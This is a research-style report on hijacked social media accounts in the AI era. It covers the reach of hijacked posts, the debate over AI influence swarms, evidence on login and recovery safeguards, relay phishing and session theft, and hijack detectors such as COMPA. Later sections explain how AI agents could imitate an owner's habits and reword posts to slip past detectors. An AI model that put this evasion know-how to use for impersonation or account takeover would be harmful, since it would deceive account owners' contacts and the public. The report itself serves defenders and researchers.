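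That could delay the alarm, but an owner who can still log in will see the conversations, and a friend who telephones will reach the real person. IntelEye also had little success using agents with strangers. Agents may be most useful in private messages to people who already trust the owner, where neither the platform nor other readers are likely to notice.

### What ten times as many accounts would achieve

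Suppose that agents let the Bluesky hijackers seize ten times as many accounts, with everything else unchanged. The campaign produced up to about 2,000 posts with an average of 50 views each. Ten times as many accounts would give:

*20,000 posts × 50 views per post = 1,000,000 views*

A million views would be one for every 42 Bluesky users. To reach that total, the hijackers would need between 10,000 and 20,000 accounts, if each posted once or twice. That is possible, since hijackers took about 20,000 accounts in the Instagram breach. But even with that many accounts, they would probably get fewer than a million views. Sensible hijackers use their best accounts first, so the additional ones would tend to have fewer active followers. Bluesky could also spot a larger wave of similar posts more easily.

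Choosing a better account can make a much larger difference. If a tenth of the SEC's nearly 600,000 followers had seen the false announcement, that one post would have had about 60,000 views. Getting that many views would take 1,200 posts at the Bluesky average.

Pfeffer and colleagues found that views fade quickly, so how long a hijacker's post stays up matters mostly in the first hours. An agent helps the hijacker considerably by delaying the alarm from five minutes to an hour, but hardly at all by delaying it from the second day to the third.

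The costs support the same conclusion. If an agent could break into a social media account for the $50 that each website cost, a thousand accounts would cost $50,000. If each account then posted twice and each post got the average number of views on Bluesky, the hijacker would pay 50 cents per view, far more than an ordinary online advertisement costs. Spending $50, or even $50,000, on one account that investors or voters watch closely could make much more sense. Cheaper break-ins by agents may therefore increase the danger to prominent accounts more than they increase mass hijacking, for which leaked passwords remain cheaper.

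Views are also easy to fake. The Malaysian platform let customers set how many fake views a target would get, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account.

### The argument over AI swarms

The formula treats each post separately, but some researchers worry about what many accounts could do together. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a 2026 policy article in *Science* by Schroeder and colleagues, describes a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a common goal. The agents vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Such a network would be harder to detect than older ones, whose accounts often posted identical text.

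The main risk the article describes is false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what the people around them seem to believe. A thousand accounts that appear to belong to different neighbours and agree in different words might influence someone who would ignore a single propaganda post. Agents could also join a community, learn how its members talk and test which messages work.

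Government officials had voiced similar fears before the article appeared. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, on campaigns "at a speed, at a scale that we've never seen before". Leaked documents suggested that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, but they don't show how many people it persuaded.

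Other researchers think such fears are exaggerated. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that false stories were already plentiful and were read mostly by a small group of people who often look for them, so producing more would not create more demand. They thought better quality would add little, because crude fakes already work on people who want to believe them. They also doubted that personalised messages would persuade many people, since targeted political advertising has had only small effects.

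The evidence from 2026 mostly supports sceptics who doubt that agents' campaigns reach many people. Officials who investigated the campaigns described them as crude, and most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but questions whether they change public opinion. The best evidence against the sceptics is the Iranian accounts' 80,000 followers. If most of those followers were real Americans, agents built a sizeable audience from nothing in about six months.

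The sceptics' argument applies less well to conversation than to false articles. They were writing before agents could run accounts for months, and a reader who doesn't seek out false stories may still answer a friendly stranger in a local group. In experiments, AI persuaded people more through conversation than through a fixed message, but a chatbot that covertly promoted a position for eight weeks had only a small effect. Nobody has measured whether many seemingly independent agents persuade people more than a single agent does.

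Some of the disagreement is about timing, since Schroeder and colleagues describe what swarms could become, while their critics mostly assess what AI has done so far. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the New York Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user", and expected such campaigns to become more common. Investigators are least likely to find the campaigns that blend in best, so the crude ones they have caught may not be typical.

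Hijacked accounts could weaken the sceptics' case, because they supply the audience that fake accounts struggle to find. A swarm that controlled a few hundred real people's accounts would have their friends, histories and places in local groups from the first day. But any of the owners might notice the hijacking at any moment, a risk that a network of invented people does not face.

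## Evidence on login and account-recovery safeguards

Someone must break into a victim's account before an AI agent can use it to reassure the victim's friends. Large field studies show that requiring a second proof of identity stops most attackers who have only a stolen password. There is less evidence about attacks aimed at specific people, and very little about account recovery.

### How each login safeguard works

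Entering a text-message code proves that the person logging in can read messages sent to a particular phone number. The code stops a program that tries leaked passwords, because the program cannot read the message. The code fails against a SIM swap, which sends the owner's messages to the thief.

An authenticator app does not depend on the phone number, so a SIM swap doesn't help the thief. During set-up, the app and the service store the same secret. Each later combines this secret with the current time to calculate a short code, and the service checks that the two codes match. But the owner can still type the code into a fake login page.

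Physical security keys and passkeys don't use a code. The owner's device creates two linked numbers, a private key that the service never receives and a public key that the service stores. When the owner logs in, the service sends a random challenge, and the device replies with a signature:

*signature = sign(private key, challenge, website address)*

When an owner logs in with a passkey, the service checks the device's signature with the public key. The browser supplies the website address, so a scammer cannot talk the owner into giving a different one. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) explains that the device refuses to sign for a lookalike address, even if the owner believes the page is real. A thief who breaks into the service's database finds only public keys, which cannot produce signatures.

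A physical security key stores the private key in hardware. Services such as Apple's iCloud Keychain instead copy most passkeys, in encrypted form, between the owner's devices. This makes losing a phone less serious, but the owner's Apple or Google account then needs good protection too. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) studied ways around FIDO2, the technology behind both, including passing a real login challenge to the victim to sign. They found that such attacks take substantial effort and that FIDO2's claimed resistance to phishing largely holds.

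### Google's study of real hijacking attempts

When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for extra proof of identity, even if the user has not turned on two-factor authentication. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often hijackers failed to provide it. The study used logins from February to May 2018 and identified the hijackers from separate records of stolen passwords and known attacks. The data covered 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had targeted 214 particular accounts.

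| Proof requested | Bots blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 2 out of 2 |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Text-message code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Authenticator app code | 100% | 94% | Too few cases |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Typing the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
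| Naming the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

Asking the owner to type in a fact is weak protection, because a phishing page can collect it too. Phone prompts worked better than text-message codes, possibly because they show where the login is coming from and on what kind of device. The wording of a message also matters. Doerfler and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers persuaded half the participants to hand over a text-message code, but only 8% when the text contained a better warning.

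The figures for bots probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked and would have given up at any challenge. The best reason to trust security keys is how they work, since the results for them rest on so few cases that the margin of error for bulk phishing was 28 percentage points. Thomas and Moscicki (2019) also report in *New research* that no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation, but they do not say how many such users there were.

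Targeted attackers also try more than once. Thomas and Moscicki describe criminals who charged about $750 to break into one account and sometimes kept trying for over a month. If a safeguard blocks a share *b* of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, then after *n* attempts:

*chance of getting in = 1 − bⁿ*

Text-message codes blocked 76% of targeted challenges, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 75% of the time. With phone prompts, the figure would be about 41%. Real attempts are not independent, since a victim who spots the first may be more careful with the second, but a high block rate for a single attempt can still make a politician or editor feel safer than they are.

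Google estimated in 2019 that only one user in a million faced attackers like these. AI agents could increase that proportion by doing the research and correspondence that made the service expensive, and the last column of the table would then be relevant to more people.

### Microsoft's study of work accounts

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) covers accounts that employers and other institutions had set up with Microsoft. Specialists examined a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. They confirmed 1,525 takeovers of accounts with two-factor authentication and 15,195 of accounts without it.

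Nobody could inspect every account, so the researchers borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to count under-reported events:

*estimated takeovers = confirmed takeovers ÷ share of all takeovers that reviewers found*

They estimated the share from random samples of accounts. It was about 2.6% for accounts with two-factor authentication and 0.21% for the rest, which gave totals of roughly 59,000 and 7.1 million takeovers. The risk over the period was 0.0079% with a second factor and 1.0071% without:

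*risk reduction = 1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071 = 99.22%*

This result depends heavily on the estimated shares, because the confirmed takeovers differ by a factor of 10, while the estimated totals differ by a factor of about 119. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Employers that require a second factor may train their staff better, or may have added the requirement because criminals attack them more often.

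Meyer and colleagues also report that more than 99.99% of accounts with two-factor authentication stayed secure, but so did about 99% of accounts without it.

Their second test is more convincing because all the accounts in it came under attack. It covered 7,861 accounts with two-factor authentication on which attackers had tried a leaked password. The second factor stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Both text-message and authenticator app codes were far better than a password alone, with failure rates of 1.66% and 0.99% respectively.

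Google and Microsoft employees did most of this research on their own companies' products. Outsiders could not easily have done it, because only the companies have the login records. The data are also old, and phishers have since found an easier way to get past codes.

### Phishing that relays the code

In a relay attack, the phisher's page sits between the victim and the real website. It passes on the password and then the one-time code while the code still works, and keeps the cookie that the real site returns. Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* (2025) links the rise of such attacks to the spread of two-factor authentication, which stops criminals from logging in with a password alone.

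Attackers can rent tools for stealing login codes. Tycoon 2FA, a subscription service active since at least August 2023, supplied fake login pages and captured codes as victims typed them, according to Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption*. ThaiCERT's *Europol and Microsoft Dismantle Tycoon 2FA Phishing Infrastructure* (2026) links it to at least 96,000 victims and to 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft was blocking by mid-2025. Microsoft, Europol and their partners seized 330 of its domains in March 2026 (CyberScoop, 2026), but the service kept operating, according to CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*.

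Relay attacks probably account for a larger share of successful account takeovers than of attempted ones. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* (Microsoft, 2025) classified more than 97% of attacks on logins between April and June 2025 as password guessing, including attempts with common or leaked passwords, and only 0.24% as relay attacks. These figures count attempts, and a program can make millions of guesses that all fail. A relay attack starts with a person who has already been fooled into typing a password, so each attempt is probably more likely to succeed.

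### Evidence on passkeys

A passkey should stop a relay attack because it is tied to the real site's address. However, no large field study appears to have compared takeover rates among people with and without passkeys, and the best recent data are about convenience.

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) combines figures from companies that offer passkeys. The Alliance, an industry group that promotes them, reports that 93% of passkey logins succeeded, compared with 63% of logins by other methods, and that passkey logins took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 31.2 seconds for the alternatives. It also reports that the companies had 81% fewer help-desk incidents about logins. People who choose passkeys may be more comfortable with technology, which could explain part of the difference. Still, passkeys seem to make logging in easier, which is unusual for a security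 measure.

Bhardwaj and Sastry found that major services mainly offer passkeys alongside passwords and codes, so a phisher can ignore the passkey and ask for the password. An account owner gets a passkey's full benefit only by turning off the methods a phisher can exploit, if the service allows it.

Criminals have also begun to exploit passkey setup. *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* (Jadhav, 2026) describes messages that tricked people into authorising an attacker's access while they thought they were improving their security. *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attackers then stole data. The victims approved the attackers' access themselves, so none of this breaks the passkey's signature.

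A thief who gets into an account can add their own passkey. They can then get back in until someone removes that passkey, even if the owner changes the password and logs out every device. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) reports on a phishing kit that does this.

Microsoft continues to recommend the technology. In its 2026 report, Microsoft (2026) lists passkeys and other phishing-resistant logins among the best safeguards.

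### Stolen sessions

No login method, including passkeys, can stop a thief who copies the session cookie after login, as the criminals who stole YouTube channels did. Malware that steals login tokens accounted for 2.4% of attacks in Microsoft's 2025 figures, ten times the share of relay phishing.

One response is to tie the session to the owner's device. Google's version, Device Bound Session Credentials, gives each session its own private key, stored on the computer. The browser regularly proves that it still has the key and receives a fresh cookie in return, so a copied cookie soon stops working elsewhere. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced the feature for Chrome on Windows in April 2026. In May, Google turned it on by default in that version of Chrome for customers of Workspace, its office software (Google, *Prevent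 account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026).

Google says it has seen "a significant reduction in session theft" for sessions with this protection, but gives no number. Websites also have to add support for it. Malicious software that remains on the owner's computer may still be able to act from there, because the key is there too.

### How many accounts have protection

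Adoption figures for multifactor authentication vary widely because they measure different things. In 2024, 41% of Microsoft's business customers used it, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*. Twitter, where users choose whether to turn it on, reported that 2.6% of active accounts had a second factor in the second half of 2021, and about three-quarters of those used text messages. In 2023, Twitter limited text-message codes to paying users.

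Passkeys have spread quickly among the companies that promote them. In the FIDO Alliance's index, 36% of accounts had a passkey and 26% of logins used one. Microsoft says hundreds of millions of people use passkeys on its consumer services every day. Bhardwaj and Sastry's census found more limited support among the 100,000 most popular websites. They detected passkey support on 9,397, about 12% of those their software could examine. Three-quarters of the 9,397 offered login through an outside company such as Google, so a user might have a passkey with Google and none with the site itself. In workplaces, the FIDO Alliance (2026) found that 57% of organisations still used a phishable method for employees' main daily login.

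Google recommends its Advanced Protection Program, which requires a passkey or security key, to politicians, journalists and news organisations, but platforms do not seem to publish how many of them protect their accounts.

Meta's Facebook Protect programme made two-factor authentication compulsory for some politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and others. In December 2021 Meta said that more than 1.5 million accounts had joined, nearly 950,000 of which had newly turned on two-factor authentication. In early tests, over 90% of the people required to join did so within a month. These figures show that the requirement raised adoption, but the announcement gave no takeover rates from which to judge how many hijackings it prevented.

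The programme also locked people out of their accounts. In March 2022, users reported losing access because they had missed the deadline, and some had ignored Facebook's emails about it because the messages looked like phishing. Losing an account during a campaign could hurt a politician whether a hacker or a security policy caused it.

Google said in February 2022 that it had automatically turned on two-step verification for more than 150 million people, and that compromises of their accounts had fallen by half. This is a much smaller reduction than Microsoft's 99%, probably in part because Google was already challenging suspicious logins. A company that already does this may more realistically expect two-step verification to halve takeovers.

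### Recovery as a separate way in

A strong login does not protect an account if recovery is weak, as the 2026 Instagram takeovers showed.

Google's 2019 study shows how hard it is to find proof of ownership that thieves don't also have. The table compares how often owners passed each test during recovery with how often phishers passed it in the security data.

| Proof requested | Owners who passed | Phishers who passed |
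|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 55% | 1% |
| Text-message code | 42% | 4% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 22% | 8% |
| Security question | 22% | 7% |
| Date the owner created the account | 13% | 9% |
| Typing the phone number on file | 61% | 74% |
| Code sent to any email address | 19% | 39% |

Phishers were better than owners at supplying the phone number, and almost as good at giving the date the account was created. The comparison is rough, because the phishers' figures also include ordinary logins, and an owner who gave up or chose another test counts as a failure. Google could also ask several questions in a row and block recovery from suspicious devices, so it did not rely on a single weak answer.

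Strict checks can also keep legitimate users out of their accounts. About half of recovery attempts succeeded in the same session, and 93.8% of users had got in within a week. The remaining 6% may not all have been locked out for good, since some may not have tried again. In another part of the research, Google challenged people who were logging in normally, and 38% did not have their phone with them and 34% could not recall their backup email address. Printed recovery codes, the usual advice for this problem, worked in only 7% of recovery challenges, although the sample was small.

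People who routinely used two-factor authentication did much better. They logged in within the same session 88.2% of the time, about the same as people with only a password, and 98.4% got in within a week. Most of them expected to need a second device and had it nearby. Turning on two-factor authentication may therefore cause fewer lockouts than an unexpected challenge does, provided the owner registers a spare second factor.

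FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys* (2026) found that concerns about recovering access after losing a passkey were slowing adoption at work, although 89% of organisations were confident they could restore it. That figure measures their confidence rather than how often recovery succeeds. Employers can also check an employee's identity in person, which social networks usually cannot do.

### Delays, warnings and human review

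A service can make a stolen account harder to keep by delaying sensitive changes. Microsoft makes people wait 30 days if they replace all the security details on a personal account. Apple's Stolen Device Protection, introduced in 2024, makes anyone away from familiar places wait an hour before changing an Apple account password. The right delay depends on how quickly the owner is likely to notice the theft. An hour may be enough for someone whose phone has just been stolen, but it would not have helped the Bluesky users who had not looked at their accounts for days.

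A delay helps little if the owner doesn't know about it, so the service should also send a notice to the old address. Google may also keep offering to send codes to a previous recovery phone for a week after someone changes the number, so the owner can undo the change. These safeguards fail if the thief also controls the old inbox or number, or if the owner no longer checks it. Too many warnings can also lead people to ignore them, or give phishers a familiar message to copy.

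Human reviewers can handle cases that fixed rules get wrong, such as an owner who has lost a phone and an email account at once. But callers can deceive staff, as they did at Twitter in 2020, and voice cloning makes it unsafe to identify someone by voice. Reviewers therefore need evidence that a persuasive caller cannot invent, such as approval from a second registered person or a call to a number that was on file before the request.

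The three measures suit different accounts. A delay with a notice costs the service little and works for millions of ordinary users. Human review is expensive, so it makes most sense for news agencies, officials and others whose accounts could do wide harm. A 30-day wait would be dangerous for them because they may need to correct a false post within minutes. The service could let the verified owner stop all posting immediately while it takes longer to decide who gets control.

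Nobody appears to have published takeover rates with and without any of these measures. Researchers have studied how usable account recovery is, and *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) cites an analysis by Gerlitz and colleagues of usability flaws at 78 popular websites. A platform could test delays by randomly assigning different waiting times and counting thefts and locked-out owners in each group.

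### Accounts that several people share

Most safeguards are designed for accounts with one owner. A newsroom's account may have a dozen editors working in shifts, and sending login codes to one person's phone inconveniences the others. Staff may forward codes in a group chat or turn the second factor off, as happened at the SEC.

Giving each person a separate login is safer than sharing one password. Facebook pages and YouTube channels allow this, and X lets an owner delegate posting to other accounts. Each employee can then use their own passkey, and when someone leaves, the organisation can remove their access without changing a shared password. It can also let most staff post without letting them change the recovery address. The organisation still has to protect every login, since a hijacker needs only one that can post.

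Outside apps connected to an account are easier to forget. An attacker can trick an employee into approving a malicious app, and Microsoft warned in 2025 that the app can keep its access after a password reset. These attacks made up only 0.0005% of the total Microsoft counted, but one approved app may be able to post to a large audience. Organisations can reduce the risk by letting only an administrator approve apps and by removing those they no longer use. They should take the same care with newsletter services, because the hackers who sent Ukrainska Pravda's false report used one.

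### How the safeguards compare

AI agents threaten these safeguards mainly where a person must judge whether a request is genuine. In a summary of its 2026 report, Microsoft agrees with Anthropic and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI makes existing attacks easier but does not create new kinds of attack. An agent can give someone a more convincing reason to share a code, but it cannot make a passkey work on the wrong website. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each safeguard works, because no field study has tested these safeguards against agents.

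| Safeguard | Attack it addresses | Measured effect | Strength of evidence | Do AI agents weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message codes | Leaked passwords | Stopped 98.3% of attacks with leaked passwords, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks | Strong for leaked passwords; dated for phishing | Yes, by persuading more people to share codes |
| Authenticator app codes | Leaked passwords and SIM swaps | Stopped 99% of attacks with leaked passwords and 94% of bulk phishing | Strong for leaked passwords; dated for phishing | Yes, in the same way |
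| Phone prompts | Leaked passwords and some phishing | Stopped 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks | Moderate | Yes, by persuading people to approve them |
| Security keys and passkeys | Leaked passwords, false login pages and relayed codes | No failures in Google's small samples of security keys; no comparable figure for passkeys | Strong on design; limited field data | Hardly at login; more during set-up and recovery |
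| Two-factor authentication by default | Low adoption | Half as many compromised accounts at Google | Moderate; one company's figure | Depends on the second factor |
| Sessions tied to a device | Stolen cookies | A "significant reduction", without a number | Weak | Probably little |
| Delays and notices to the old address | Fraudulent recovery | None published | Weak | Little, if the owner reads the notice |
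| Human review | Fraudulent recovery | None published; several known failures | Weak | Yes, through cloned voices and convincing stories |
| Separate staff logins and limits on apps | Shared passwords and forgotten access | None published | Weak | Somewhat, because agents can approach every employee |

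## Detecting a hijacked account and limiting the damage

No login safeguard stops every hijacker, so platforms also need to detect when someone other than the owner is posting. Owners cannot always report a hijacking themselves. On New Year's Day 2014, hijackers used Skype's Twitter account to warn people against Microsoft's email products, and users retweeted the message more than 8,000 times before Skype's staff removed it. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to argue for automatic detection. Their system, COMPA, was the first designed to find hijacked social media accounts.

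### How COMPA works

COMPA relies on the fact that people use social media in fairly regular ways. It works in four steps.

1. **Build a profile.** COMPA collects an account's past posts and counts the hours at which they appeared, the apps that sent them, their languages and hashtags, the websites they linked to and the people they mentioned. On Facebook it also checks whether the owner mostly contacts people in the same area. It skips accounts with fewer than 10 posts.
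2. **Score a new post on each habit, from 0 (normal) to 1 (very unusual).** Every post has an app and a language. If the account has never used that app before, the score is 1. If it uses the app at least as often as its average app, the score is 0. Otherwise the score is 1 minus the app's share of past posts. A post need not mention anyone, so COMPA scores mentions differently. A familiar name scores 0, and a new name scores the share of past posts that mentioned nobody.
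3. **Combine the scores.** COMPA multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The researchers calculated the weights for Twitter from 5,236 labelled tweets, 94 of them malicious. The app had the largest weight (3.3), followed by mentions (1.4), links (0.96), the hour (0.88), language (0.58) and hashtags (0.39).
4. **Compare the total with a threshold.** A post above the threshold breaks the account's profile.

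Suppose an account has 100 past posts, all in English. The owner sent 80 from a phone app and 20 from the website, and 70 of the posts mentioned nobody. The table scores four new posts on three habits, using the Twitter weights and an invented threshold of 3.

| New post | App (× 3.3) | Mentions (× 1.4) | Language (× 0.58) | Total | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, from the usual phone app | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
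| Hijacker, from the website, tagging a stranger | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 3.62 | Yes |
| Hijacker, from the website, tagging nobody | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.64 | No |
| Owner, trying a new app | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 | Yes |

The website scores 0.8 because it sent 20% of past posts, fewer than the average of 50 posts per app. COMPA gets the last two posts wrong. A threshold of 2.5 would catch both hijackers but still flag the owner, while one of 3.5 would clear the owner but still miss the second hijacker.

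### Famous accounts and mass campaigns

Legitimate owners trigger false alarms more often on some accounts than on others. Egele and colleagues checked the latest 100 tweets from each of 78 news organisations and popular companies. For 48 of them, at most two tweets did not fit the account's profile, and for AP, Reuters and Skype every tweet fit. At the other extreme, 47 of the Guardian's tweets did not fit, probably because several people ran the account with different apps.

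Among randomly chosen users, 4% of tweets did not fit the user's profile. The researchers received about 15 million tweets a day, a tenth of Twitter's public traffic, so that rate would have produced 600,000 alarms a day, almost all of them false.

For ordinary accounts, COMPA therefore looks for a campaign. It groups posts from the same hour that share four consecutive words or link to nearly the same address, then checks how many posts in the group break their own accounts' profiles. It treats the accounts as hijacked if the share is high enough:

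*required share = the larger of 0.1 and (0.82 − 0.005 × number of posts in the group)*

The threshold is 77% for a group of 10 posts, 32% for a group of 100, and 10% for a group of 144 or more. It is higher for small groups because a few people may use the same phrase by coincidence. COMPA also exempts popular apps that post standard messages, such as one that announces how far a user has run.

This method cannot protect a single famous account, because one false announcement has no similar posts to be grouped with. COMPA can detect a hijacking of such an account from a single post only if the owner has very regular habits, as AP did.

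The researchers ran COMPA on 1.4 billion tweets from May to August 2011 and 106 million Facebook posts from 2007 to 2009. It flagged 343,229 Twitter accounts by comparing wording, of which 12,382 (3.6%) were false alarms. It also flagged 11,499 Facebook accounts, with the same false alarm rate. These rates are shares of flagged accounts, while the 4% above is a share of all tweets. The researchers estimated that COMPA missed about 4% of hijacked Twitter accounts. Their total of 383,613 hijacked accounts may count some twice, because it adds the accounts found through similar wording to those found through similar links.

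COMPA also flagged four well-known hijackings, including those of AP and Skype. AP's staff normally posted through SocialFlow, a publishing tool, and included a link, but the hijackers posted from Twitter's website without one. These four detections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had set COMPA's threshold so that it would catch them.

A fake hijacking provides a more independent test of COMPA. In July 2013, the restaurant chain Chipotle posted 12 strange messages and let people believe that hackers had written them. Three days later, it admitted that it had staged the incident for publicity. COMPA found only one difference from the account's habits, a lack of mentions, and did not raise an alarm. A similar check could help a platform assess an owner's claim that hackers wrote an embarrassing post, although a real hijacker using the owner's phone might also pass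 it.

### What changes when AI imitates the owner

COMPA does not examine writing style. Language and hashtags, the two habits it takes from the text, account for 13% of the weight on Twitter (0.97 out of 7.51). A model that copied the owner's prose perfectly would therefore gain little against COMPA, though it could defeat a detector that relied on style.

An AI agent could also copy the account's usual hours, links and mentions, all of which are public. Egele and colleagues thought gathering this information would take an attacker considerable time and computing power. That is less of an obstacle now. For example, the agent that impersonated an Iranian activist had read about 8,400 of his posts.

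Imitating the owner's tools is harder than changing the words of a post. To post through AP's usual software, the hijackers would have had to break into that as well. A platform can also see the internet address and browser behind each post, which the researchers could not. Rewording a post with a language model does not make a stranger's computer look like the owner's. *A Survey of Social Cybersecurity* (2025) recommends an immediate identity check when someone logs in from a new place or device. Malicious software on the owner's computer might still get past such a check.

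AI may interfere more with the search for campaigns. If a model words every post differently, the posts may share no four consecutive words, and COMPA would not group them. The researchers expected attackers to try this and suggested comparing the pages that links lead to. Platforms could also compare videos and posting times, which rewording does not change.

### Detectors since COMPA

Some later detectors depend more on the text. Seyler, Li and Zhai (2018), in *Identifying Compromised Accounts on Social Media Using Statistical Text Analysis*, used differences between the owner's language and the attacker's, and tested this on more than 129 million tweets. Farazmanesh, Foroutan and Jalaly Bidgoly (2022), in *Compromised account detection using authorship verification*, reached 89% accuracy using only an account's latest post. Both studies predate today's models. In Gupta and Ishihara's experiment,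 even the best model produced a convincing imitation in only about a third of attempts. Such detectors may therefore still catch many hijackers, but they are likely to get worse as models improve.

Two studies from 2026 use signals that depend less on wording. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) turned each account's history into a string of symbols recording whether the user posted, replied or shared something, and whether a post contained text, a link or an image, but not what it said. The researchers cut the string into sections and measured how much the account's behaviour changed between them. People's behaviour usually changed moderately, while automated accounts changed either very little or a great deal.

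They did test the method on AI-written posts, from 1,140 accounts in a network that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bots it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.94 out of 1. Two simpler methods, which looked for accounts that shared the same posts or were active at the same times, scored 0.99. On 32 real influence campaigns, the new method averaged 0.88 and the best older method averaged 0.76.

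These accounts belonged to bots and propagandists, and the researchers did not test the method on hijacked accounts. They mention that a dormant account suddenly becoming very active could be a warning sign, which would fit some takeovers. But many victims on Bluesky described a single propaganda post, which would barely change a measure that compares long stretches of activity. The researchers had also trained the detector on other accounts in the same campaign, which a platform can't do when a campaign is new.

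Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared text with account history, such as age and number of followers, as ways to detect bots among 2,432 Twitter accounts. When given a random bot and a random human, the history-based detector rated the bot more suspicious 97.7% of the time, and the text-based one 83.0%. Katyal then edited the bots' posts to look more human, using fixed rules to imitate what an AI model would do. In that test, the text-based detector fell from 84.2% to 78.5%, while the history-based one hardly changed.

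A hijacked account, however, has a genuine history, so this detector would probably classify it as human. In Katyal's data, 46% of the humans had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so a stolen badge would help a hijacker look human. Katyal acknowledges that detecting stolen accounts requires a different signal, a sudden break from past behaviour, which COMPA already used.

The most relevant recent test comes from Meta and concerns business accounts that hijackers use to run fraudulent ads. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026), Palma, Kim and colleagues had an AI agent investigate suspicious accounts, using evidence such as payment patterns and the age of the advertised website, and compared its verdicts with specialists' verdicts on 397 difficult cases. They also tested a setup in which the agent gathered the evidence and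 a separate set of learned rules made the decision. The counts in the table are calculated from the precision and detection rates they report.

| Who decided | Accounts flagged | Flagged correctly | Share of hijacked accounts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent alone | 184 | 46 (25%) | 92% |
| Agent's evidence with learned rules | 74 | 33 (45%) | 66% |
| Trained human reviewers | 51 | 26 (51%) | 52% |

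The agent missed few hijackings but wrongly flagged 138 businesses. The rules removed 97 of those false alarms but also caused 13 real hijackings to be missed. Overall, the rules did about as well as the human reviewers, and the small difference could easily be chance. The most common mistake was to confuse a hijacked account with one whose real owner was breaking the rules. The study used the hardest cases, so error rates across all accounts should be lower. It did not test whether AI-written advertisements were harder to catch.

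The 2026 review *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that bot detectors often perform better in tests than in practice, because researchers draw the training and test accounts at random from the same data. It recommends training a detector on an earlier period and testing it on a later one, and having people review unusual cases instead of relying on a fixed threshold. Meta's results suggest that human review would be of limited help, because trained reviewers missed almost half of the hijacked accounts.

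No published study appears to have tested a detector on hijacked accounts whose new posts came from an AI that was imitating the owner.

### How long responses take

A reported "response time" can mean the time until a public warning, the removal of a post or the owner regaining control of the account. The delays in the table are measured from the first false or unauthorised post.

| Account | What happened | Delay |
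|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2013 | A reporter warned readers | 2 minutes |
| SEC, 2024 | The chair warned readers | 15 minutes |
| SEC, 2024 | Staff deleted the post | About 30 minutes |
| Skype, 2014 | Staff deleted the post | More than two hours, or more than a day |
| Nigerian Army, 2026 | The army noticed the intrusion | About 70 minutes |
| Nigerian Army, 2026 | The army regained control | 71 days |

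Egele and colleagues give both figures for Skype in different parts of their paper. They suggest the holiday caused the delay, since the hijackers posted at an hour when the account was normally active.

The Nigerian Army's X account began posting about memecoins, cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes, at about 3:50 pm on 29 August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigerian Army X Account Hit in Second Military Cyber Breach* (2026). The army called this "attempted" unauthorised access, but also said it was working to restore "exclusive administrative control", which implies that somebody else had some control. The army detected the intrusion at about 5 pm and announced the account's return on 8 November, according to Nwafor's *Nigerian army restores official X account* (2026).

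allAfrica reported on 31 August that the latest visible post dated from before the breach, so someone had apparently removed the memecoin posts within two days. For the rest of those ten weeks, the main harm was that the army could not use the account.

It is unclear why the Nigerian Army took two months to recover its X account. Mohammed (2026), in *Nigerian Army regains control of X account two months after hacking*, reported that the army did not explain how it had restored the account or say who was responsible. The hijackers may have changed the recovery details, or X may have struggled to work out who could act for the army. Either problem would be easier to solve if an organisation had registered several named administrators with the platform before an attack.

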